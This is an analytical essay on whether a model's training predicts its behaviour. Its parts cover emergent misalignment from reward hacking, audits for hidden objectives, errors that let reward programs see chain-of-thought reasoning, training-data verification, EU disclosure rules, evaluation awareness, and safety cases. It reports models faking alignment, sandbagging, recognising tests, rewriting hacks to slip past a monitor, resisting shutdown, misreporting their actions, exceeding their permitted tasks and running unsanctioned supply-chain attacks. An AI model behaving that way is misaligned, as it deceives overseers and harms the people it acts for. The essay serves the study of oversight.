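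In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to reward hack in coding tasks of the kind used to train the company's products. In some tests the model then became broadly misaligned, pretending to share its developers' aims and doing things that resembled sabotage. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern over the course of training. Misalignment rose clearly once a model started to hack, but not in models that never learned to. A developer who knew only that training had rewarded passing tests wouldn't know which kind of model it had.

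The most surprising finding comes from *Shallow Beliefs*, which also trained models with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. These models learned to hack too, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. A boy who learns to punch in a boxing gym practises the same movement as one who learns by robbing smaller children, but most parents would expect them to turn out differently. Something similar may happen in the model. If the prompt permits hacking, the examples fit a model that follows instructions and are no longer evidence of one that cheats.

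One problem with this explanation is that telling the model the same thing in another way didn't help. Before the reward training, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model affirmed this belief under hostile questioning and in debate, and it approved of its own hacks. Yet the documents didn't protect it from emergent misalignment, as the paper's subtitle states. A model's stated beliefs about an act are evidently a poor guide to how practising the act will change the model.

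A good score after such a remedy may still mislead. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model behaves well until a certain kind of situation comes up. The inoculation result is also a problem for anyone who relies on knowledge of training, because a single instruction changed what kind of model came out while the tasks and rewards stayed the same. A summary that listed only the tasks and rewards would not distinguish the two models.

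### Predicting behaviour from the training data

If side effects follow from the data in some regular way, it should be possible to predict them. Wang and colleagues tried to do this without training the model on the data. They ran the data through the model, averaged its internal activity, and added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered test questions. They used the resulting shift in its answers as their forecast. They tested the method on data that people and language models had screened to look innocent, although training on it would make Qwen3-14B favour a particular animal, politician or place. The table shows how often the model named each one as its favourite.

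| Favourite that the data promoted | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. For Reagan the direction is right but the size is badly wrong, and for New York even the direction is wrong. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which nobody could do before knowing the outcome. Still, the method detected some effects, while a keyword search and a reading of the data by GPT-4o both forecast zero every time. For pandas it was also five or six times faster than fine-tuning, though with a model this small, fine-tuning would have given the right answer in 42 minutes.

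Ye and colleagues ran the largest test so far. They used automated searches to collect 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses that changed a small model's behaviour when it was trained on them. Each set encouraged one of eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One set contains everyday questions with nothing upsetting in them, and the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

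They then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the sets and say which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Four failed an attention check, and the other 21 were right in 63 per cent of 168 attempts. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most sets cause several of the behaviours. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86 per cent of the time on the same sets. When only the behaviour that each set was meant to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

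The figure of 86 per cent overstates the model's skill, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the sets happened to cause. Someone who gave that answer for every set, without reading any of them, would apparently have beaten the human experts. Ye and colleagues think shutdown resistance is so common because this sort of fine-tuning makes the model more likely to engage with such questions instead of giving a stock refusal. That explanation would also fit the result with the secure code.

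In some ways this test is harder than a developer's task. The searches targeted data whose effects are difficult to guess, and the experts spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each set. A developer's staff have months, and most of their data probably has no such surprises. In other ways the test is easier, since a developer doesn't get a list of eight possible effects that includes at least one right answer. When language models had four guesses to name the effect without a list, none matched for 19 per cent of the sets. Real post-training data is also far larger and more mixed than 150 examples, and nobody knows how well these results carry over to it.

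Automated readers already predict a model's dispositions from its training data better than people do, and these predictions may improve. For now, an expert who reads the training examples knows a little more about those dispositions than someone who hasn't. The son has read only the company's description of the examples, so he presumably knows less than the expert.

### How few models share a formation

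The hospital manager judged what kind of pharmacist Ruth would be by looking at other graduates, not by studying the syllabus. Looking at close relatives seems to help with models too. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the settings and first fifth of 682 real training runs and had them forecast the rest. When the forecasters could also see related runs, their error in predicting the training penalty fell by 39 per cent. But no method could reliably identify the runs that would later fail, and the penalty is a poor measure of whether a model is honest.

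Siblings of a model are easy to make when the model is small. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 siblings of one model and 100 of another. With larger models, the computation needed soon becomes prohibitive. The hospital needed 48 sound graduates to put the chance that the next one was unsound at 2 per cent. Tice and colleagues used 20,000 chip-hours per model, so 48 siblings would take 960,000 chip-hours, or 40 days on 1,000 chips. Their model was well behind the leading ones, which take far more computation to train, and no company is going to train 48 of those to release one.

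A developer's earlier models can be a poor guide to its newer ones because training changes. Anthropic has rewritten its constitution since the first Claude, and between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 it dropped a part of the training that had changed how honest the model was. The two versions therefore differ in honesty, which a user would want to predict.

Other developers' models may be more useful than this suggests. Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to search for their 6,575 sets, then fine-tuned five other models on them, the largest about eight times the size. In all five, 72 per cent of the sets caused the intended behaviour. Maiya and colleagues' character training also made three quite different models more alike. Some training evidently has much the same effect on whichever model receives it, and a developer can learn about that training by trying it on a small model.

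Surprising effects of training transfer less reliably between models. Of the training sets whose effect the automated readers had predicted correctly, 84 per cent worked in all five other models, compared with only 53 per cent of those that every reader had got wrong. A trial on a small model is therefore least reliable for side effects that nobody would think to look for.

If a company counts its last six models as close enough relatives of the new one, and all six turned out well, the formula that gave the figure of 48 still puts the chance that the new one will turn out badly at one in eight. Even six is generous, because somebody first has to establish that those models were sound, and the effect of the business data on Opus 4.7 apparently came to light only after its release.

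## Whether a model's training can be known and verified

So far the son has reasoned from his model's training as if he had an accurate account of it. The hospital manager had to work out from a diploma what had happened at Ruth's college. The son is in a worse position, because he has no diploma for his model and depends on what the company publishes. A regulator can demand more, and an outside tester sees whatever the company chooses to share. The company's staff see the most, but they can be mistaken too.

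### What a user can read

Suppose the model is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. The son can learn from the Model Spec what the company was aiming for. Developers also publish system cards, long reports that accompany new models, but these are mostly about tests. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic summarizes a range of safety tests and assessments of the models' alignment and welfare, and covers training in a section of the introduction. A system card therefore mainly offers evidence of a model's conduct.

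OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form, is the public document that deals most directly with Astra's training data. It reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion fragments of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI collected web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and its older models wrote some of the training data. OpenAI was asked to name the most relevant domains its crawler visited, but it gave only categories, such as "legal and government resources". It also reports that experienced professionals created examples of real office work, but the son can't tell from the form whether these included paying an old woman's gas bill.

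The son mainly wants to know whether the training rewarded payments that were right or only looked right. The form has no field for which answers the raters preferred or how the company calculated rewards. OpenAI also states that its disclosures about data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If the company trains Astra further and swaps in the new version, the son may find the form unchanged.

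### What European law asks for

OpenAI filled in the form because of Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act. The article requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give it to regulators on request, and give some information to companies that build on the model. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

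The summary has little about rewards because it was designed for readers with other concerns. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A novelist, for example, wants to know whether her books are in the data, and the dispositions the model got from them don't matter to her.

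The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, though the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Compliance was slow. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only the very brief descriptions of training data they had always given. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

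Most of those companies have since published some summaries. By its latest count, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack a legally required one. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to act on it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
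|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades mostly went to small or publicly funded projects, which have fewer secrets to protect. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes developers because none had listed the websites they crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its many editions. The lab's count of missing summaries is preliminary, and some may not be breaches. For example, the lab lists GPT-5.6 Sol,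 but OpenAI has published a summary for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and may not need another if Sol is a version of the same model.

Even a complete summary can be uninformative. The template asks developers to report the amount of training text in one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. The blogger Maynard compared eleven summaries and found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters. The lab also grades summaries by reading what developers wrote, so a false summary that filled in every field could presumably score well.

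Regulators can find out more than the son can. They can ask companies for documents and interview employees, according to the Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks about complying. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

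But a company's documentation gives a regulator only the company's own account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an open letter to European leaders made this point in November. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing a company used. The AI Office could fine a company for a misleading answer, but only if it found out that the answer was misleading.

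### When the company is wrong about its own training

Even the company that trains a model may not know what the training does. Anthropic knew which business data it had used to train Opus 4.7 but was surprised by the effect. In another case, it did not know what its training was doing.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic tries not to reward a model for how its reasoning looks, because that could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as before. The program that assigns rewards isn't supposed to receive the reasoning.

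In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward programs see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, which are single attempts at a task. The error was confined to office work, a small set of scientific problems, and tasks done by operating a computer's screen. It also affected two models that had already been released, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning.

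Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier errors of this kind. During the training of Opus 4.6, a separate fault exposed the reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Reward programs had also received the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that many groups were writing training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

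Redwood thinks that an audit of 100 random episodes would probably have caught the large error, provided the reader knew what to look for. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. For the small error, at 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 would include a faulty episode only about 1 per cent of the time, and an auditor would need roughly 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Yet an error near the end of training may matter more than its size suggests.

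Redwood's criticism has limits, some of which Redwood acknowledges. Anthropic relies little on the chain of thought in its safety claims, so it may have been less careful with it than with things that matter more to those claims. One of the critics also doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models show less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. And outsiders know about the errors only because Anthropic published them, so a company with no known errors may have made none or may not have looked for them.

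Before training, Anthropic checks the tasks for loopholes. It has found and fixed numerous problems this way, but it has not measured how well the checks work and knows that some faulty tasks got through. During training, automated monitors read the episodes. When Anthropic tested one of the main monitors on examples of reward hacking, the monitor reliably flagged about 90 per cent of them as severe. In one example it missed, the model had given a wrong answer so confidently that the grading program accepted it. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40 per cent of these hacks then fell below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models to get past the monitor.

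Even a company that made no errors could be wrong about its training data, because planted data can go unnoticed in a large training set. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out such tampering. Outside readers of its report have even less information, because Anthropic cut several passages to protect its intellectual property.

### Auditing with the training data and without it

An outsider with access to the training data might notice what the staff had missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such access helps. They gave a model a secret aim of writing whatever it believed would score highly with models that predict raters' choices. They first trained it on invented documents describing mistakes that such scoring models make, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those mistakes. The model went on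 to exploit others that the documents mentioned but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

Four teams who didn't know about the model's hidden aim investigated it for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three of them had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, provoked the model into odd behaviour, and used a technique that breaks its internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, did not find the aim.

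This is encouraging for anyone who wants outside auditors to see the training data, but the experiment was small, and the successful teams also had the parameters, so we can't tell how they would have done with the data alone. The data contained documents about the very mistakes the model was exploiting, and finding a few of them would have given an auditor a strong hint. The cat-loving model's lists of numbers would have given no such hint. An auditor of an ordinary commercial model also doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so she can't tell when to stop looking.

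The teams could also assume that the data they were given was the data the model had been trained on. Marks and his colleagues had no reason to deceive them, but a company under investigation might.

### Proving what a model learned from

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers tended to describe their training data in general terms that nobody could verify, especially for the later stages of training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to convince an inspector that a model was trained on the data the developer names.

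The developer gives the inspector the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at regular intervals during training. The inspector could repeat the whole training and compare the results, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing as all the developers put together. The inspector therefore needs a method that takes less computing, but the developer can easily fake the files. For example, it could claim that training started from random parameters when the starting parameters were almost the finished ones.

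The method therefore begins before training. A program calculates a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single letter changes. It then combines the hashes and a random number the developer picks into one number, the seed. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order in which the model reads the documents. If the developer later replaces one document with another, the seed and the order change, and the old checkpoints no longer match. The developer also can't write documents designed to push the parameters in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the parameters will be when the model reads those documents.

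Next the inspector tests whether the model read the documents in that order. Choi and colleagues found that just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average penalty on held-out text − penalty on d,

where the penalty is the one that training tries to lower. If held-out text has an average penalty of 3.20 and d has 3.12, then M is 0.08. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model read d. Suppose a dishonest developer invents some checkpoints by averaging two real ones. Their overall performance can look perfectly smooth, but the jumps are missing.

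The same measure can show whether a developer left out data that it claims to have used. Between two checkpoints, M rises a lot for documents the model has just read and less for held-out ones. The inspector sets a threshold so that M rose by less than this amount for a tenth of the held-out documents. Perhaps only 1 in 100 of the documents the model read would fall below it. If the developer had secretly skipped half of the documents it claims to have used, about 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5 per cent, of them would fall below the threshold. Dividing this by the 10 per cent expected if the model had read none of them gives 0.55, which is an upper limit on the fraction skipped and is close to the true figure of a half.

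Extra data is harder to detect, because the inspector has no copy of it to test. She has to take a checkpoint, train it on the listed documents, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. She has the resources to do this for only a few stretches of training. The researchers' main experiment had 18 stretches. If a developer hid extra data in nine of them, an inspector who retrained three at random would pick at least one of the nine about 90 per cent of the time. If the developer hid data in only one stretch, she would pick it one time in six. An unusually large change in the parameters between two checkpoints can help her choose where to look, but she would miss a modest amount of data hidden in a few stretches.

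Apart from the retraining, the new tests need only about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training did, if the inspector samples 1 per cent of the data. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the tests defeated all the scalable attacks that earlier researchers had published. The memorization effect was stronger in larger models, the biggest of which had about a billion parameters. Choi and colleagues don't claim a mathematical proof, and they expect that someone may find new attacks.

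The most serious gap for the son is that the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts at a task, which don't exist until training is under way, so nobody can calculate their hashes in advance. Anthropic's error occurred in this stage, and it is also where a model might learn to make payments that only look right. The inspector would at least have the training code, and if she read the reward programs closely she might notice what information they had access to. The method also can't detect small additions, such as a few planted documents.

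Companies may not want to be inspected this way, because the inspector has to see their data, code and parameters. She also needs hardware similar to theirs for the retraining. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the data never leaves it. They also suggest that an inspector without similar hardware could ask the developer to retrain a stretch and save checkpoints more often, then repeat the request for shorter and shorter pieces until one is small enough for her to check.

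### How accreditors do it

Outsiders can watch flight schools and hospitals train people, so these institutions don't need hashes to prove what they taught. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves an airline's training programme, and its inspectors can sit in on simulator sessions. The body that accredits American residencies surveys residents every year, and its site visitors interview them. If a lecturer shows films instead of teaching dosage, forty students know about it and have reason to complain, since they need the knowledge to pass.

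A model can't take the students' place, because the company's training also shaped what the model says about that training. The closest equivalent to a student is an employee who worked on the training. According to the Financial Express, the European Commission has set up a tool that lets such employees report suspected violations in confidence. But an employee who wrote office tasks for Mythos Preview probably wouldn't have known that the reward program had access to the model's reasoning, since she could have fixed the problem if she had known.

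Accreditors also have a standard to compare the training with. An inspector of an airline pilot course can check its classroom hours against the minimum set by regulation. European law requires developers to describe their training data but doesn't prescribe what a model should learn from. Even if Choi's method worked perfectly and established that a developer had told the truth about its data, someone would still have to judge whether the data was any good.

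One visit to a college covers several classes of students, but an inspector of models would have to start again each time the developer changed the data or the rewards. Even though Anthropic's error stayed the same across three models, nobody noticed it for most of that time.

Accreditation also leaves large differences between the programmes that pass. American residencies generally need it, so the programmes Asch and his colleagues ranked were presumably all accredited. A patient who knew only that her obstetrician's programme was accredited couldn't have told whether it was among the best or the worst.

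## When checks on a model can be reduced

A user who can't find out how a company trained its model, or can't judge the training, still has to decide which results to check. A rough estimate of how often the model fails is enough to start with.

### What one check is worth

Suppose a check always catches a failure. If a result is wrong with probability p, and a wrong result costs L, checking it saves p × L on average. A check that costs C is therefore worth making when

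p × L > C

If the check catches only half of the failures, the loss from a failure has to be twice as big before the check is worth running.

Before anyone has checked Ruth's work, the hospital manager expects her to make 2.1 serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions, based only on where she trained. If it costs $1 for a colleague to double-check a prescription, the check is worth paying for when an error would cost more than $1/0.00021, or about $4,800. After 300 checks have found no errors, it is worth paying for only when an error would cost more than about $50,000. The second figure assumes that an unsound pharmacist would have been no more careful with the checked prescriptions than with any others.

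The table adds Ines, whose training nobody asked about, and a language model. The developer's six earlier models all turned out well, which leaves a one-in-eight chance that the new one is unsound. Nobody knows how often sound and unsound models fail, so the table uses the pharmacists' rates of 1 in 100,000 for a sound model and 1 in 100 for an unsound one.

| | Chance of being unsound | A $1 check pays above | After 300 informative clean checks |
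|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2% | $4,800 | $50,000 |
| The model | 12.5% | $800 | $12,500 |
| Ines | 50% | $200 | $2,100 |

The son who lets a model handle his mother's post can do the same sum in pounds. Reading a letter takes perhaps £1 of his time, so if the model makes a mistake on one letter in 800, reading is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than £800. The account has only a few hundred pounds in it, so he needn't read the gas bill. A letter that changes his mother's heart tablets is worth reading, because a mistake there could cost far more than £800. He could leave the bills to the model and keep reading the hospital's letters.

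The rule is easy to misuse because p tends to rise with L. If the son puts £20,000 in the account, it becomes worth a swindler's time to write a letter that would fool this particular model. The failure rate on gas bills then underestimates the failure rate on the letters that matter most. Even without a swindler, p could rise with L if the model has learned to misbehave only when there is a lot to gain.

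Whoever pays for the check may not bear the loss. A hospital that counts only its own legal costs in L will double-check less than its patients would want.

### A million uses of one model

If 1,000 graduates of Ruth's college filled a million prescriptions between them, about 20 of the graduates would be unsound. The manager could expect about 210 serious errors, and very probably between 120 and 300.

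If one model does the same work, with the same 2 per cent chance of being unsound, the expected number of failures is still about 210. But every copy of the model has the same parameters, so the copies are all sound or all unsound. There is a 98 per cent chance of about 10 failures and a 2 per cent chance of about 10,000. An insurer could cover the graduates out of a steady premium, but an unsound model would cost it nearly 50 times the average at once.

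Copies of a model share a disposition but don't all do the same thing, because each gets a different task and a model picks its words partly by chance. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it through simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 per cent of the runs it completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software the target relies on. In the rest, the same parameters produced no such attack.

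Still, failures can spread through many copies of a model at once. Eastern Eye also reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that two models were behind the breach. A company would suspect a conspiracy if 1,000 of its employees did this, but bad dispositions in just two models could be enough to cause it among 1,000 agents.

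Shared parameters also have an advantage, because a check on one copy is evidence about all of them. Suppose a failure costs $1,000. A single check saves 21 cents on average and costs $1, so it isn't worthwhile under the simple rule. But a company planning a million uses can spend $300 on 300 test cases and drop the model if it fails any of them. That catches an unsound model 95 per cent of the time and cuts the expected number of failures from about 210 to about 20, which saves about $190,000. The rule undervalues early checks because it includes only the benefit to the case being checked. The hospital gets some of this benefit with Ruth too, but it has to start again with each new pharmacist, while one good set of tests covers everyone who uses the same version of a model.

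### Tests that a model can recognise

All of this depends on the tests being informative, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of a training method meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their developers don't want. Across 26 tests, the training cut the rate of covert acts from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But Apollo Research warns on its *Scheming research* page that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results. The rate of covert acts changed when the researchers added lines such as "This might be an alignment test" to a model's reasoning or removed them.

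The rate of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run that included no safety training.

How much a rate like that matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose an unsound model recognises one test in five, at random, and behaves well on those. It still has about a 91 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 tests, so passing all 300 remains good evidence that a model is sound. After such a result, someone who started at Ruth's 2 per cent should check only where a failure would cost more than about $35,000. That threshold drops to about $6,300 if the model recognises nine tests in ten, and if it recognises every test, the threshold stays at $4,800 however many it passes. The average can also hide the worst case, in which a model recognises only a fifth of the tests but that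 fifth includes every test that offers it a chance to steal.

Most newer findings weigh against reducing checks. Apollo reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness and sometimes underperformed on purpose. OpenAI reports an increase in reasoning about oversight, which it calls metagaming, in capability tests and games as well as alignment tests, and it warns that models may not keep writing such reasoning down. Rates based on what models write would miss any awareness they leave unwritten. Awareness may already be partly hidden, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats what a model says about being tested and how it represents this internally as not necessarily correlated. When the researchers pushed the internal activity of two Olmo 3 models and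 Qwen3-8B towards the pattern typical of tests, all three became more likely to mention being tested, though by different amounts.

Knowing how a model was trained can help a reader decide how far to trust its test results. A July 2026 paper listed by Apollo found that production reinforcement learning, the kind developers use on the models they release, makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. A buyer who knows that a model has had a lot of this training should give less weight to its clean test results, even if she knows nothing else about it.

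Informative tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol, sometimes after reasoning that the action was out of scope. Both results could be right, because the institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards and most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anybody.

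### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI had to weigh test results against everything it knew about a model's training. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, for which it had made changes to improve alignment at stages from the pretraining data to the grading of rewards. It presumably knew what it had changed since then. Anyone who knew how the new model was formed, but had no test results, would have expected it to behave about as well as Astra.

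*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not name publicly.

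The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised acts. The improvement and the fault may have had one cause, since training that rewards a model for pushing past obstacles could easily reward it for not stopping to ask, but this is a guess. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the regression. The people who knew most about the training had needed tests to discover the problem and needed more research to explain it.

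Tests don't always deserve more weight than training. OpenAI had a bad result, and bad results are usually easier to believe than good ones, because a model that recognises a test will more often hide a fault than invent one. Bad results can still mislead, though. The AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6.1 Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its conduct, and a model may take less care when it thinks nobody real can get hurt. If Astra had passed every test, OpenAI would have found it harder to decide whether to believe the results.

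### What a safety case rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. That year, Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases. The company thought a mathematical guarantee was probably out of reach but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such a limit would be very useful because that probability is the p in the rule for checks.

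Early proposals relied little on facts about how a model was trained. Researchers working on scheming suggested in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would hold even if it tried. The first two claims are about what the model can do, and the evidence for them comes from how it behaves in tests. The third is mainly about the controls. The researchers gave a supporting role to a further claim, that the model is reasonably aligned with its developers, and facts about training could help to establish it.

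OpenAI has put more emphasis on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks and should review training datasets both by hand and with AI agents. These measures concern how a model is formed. The guidelines also say developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress, which concerns its conduct. Other guidelines, on sealed test environments and live monitoring, would protect people whatever the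 model's dispositions were.

One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Whether a developer followed it is a fact about the model's formation, and it affects how much anyone should believe the model's written reasoning afterwards. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed an error in applying this guideline, which is a reason to discount some evidence of the model's conduct. The report also describes how Anthropic checked training tasks for loopholes, which is evidence about formation. Its monitoring of training episodes is evidence about both formation and conduct, since an episode records what the model did and what the training rewarded.

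OpenAI would also give several senior managers the power to veto a training run after reading its safety case, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The guidelines ask developers to track where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example whether it was used to train another model or grade its answers. This is sensible because a trait can pass from one model to another without anyone noticing.

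Outsiders have begun to test some of these claims. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI says this work complements its safety cases. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine efforts to align or control it or its successors. The four claims they will assess fall on both sides of the distinction.

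| Claim | Evidence it rests on | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave models no incentive for subversion | Formation | Training data can have effects that nobody spots by reading it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Conduct | A model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not tried it during internal use | Conduct | Monitors may have missed an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Conduct of models and monitors | A model may reason without writing it down |

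The fourth claim supports the two before it, because a clean record means little if nobody could have noticed a failure. Apollo's assessment is unusual in making a separate claim about how the model was formed. Apollo's staff could hardly establish that claim by reading the training data alone, since an expert reader does only a little better than chance at predicting the side effects of some data. The staff will also have training checkpoints and the tools to run their own tests.

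Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the access of an employee. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these assessors can't see the company's internal messages, are limited in whom they can talk to, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still thinks the four groups are good choices. Another of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce won't be able to tell the public what it learns about models used only inside the company.

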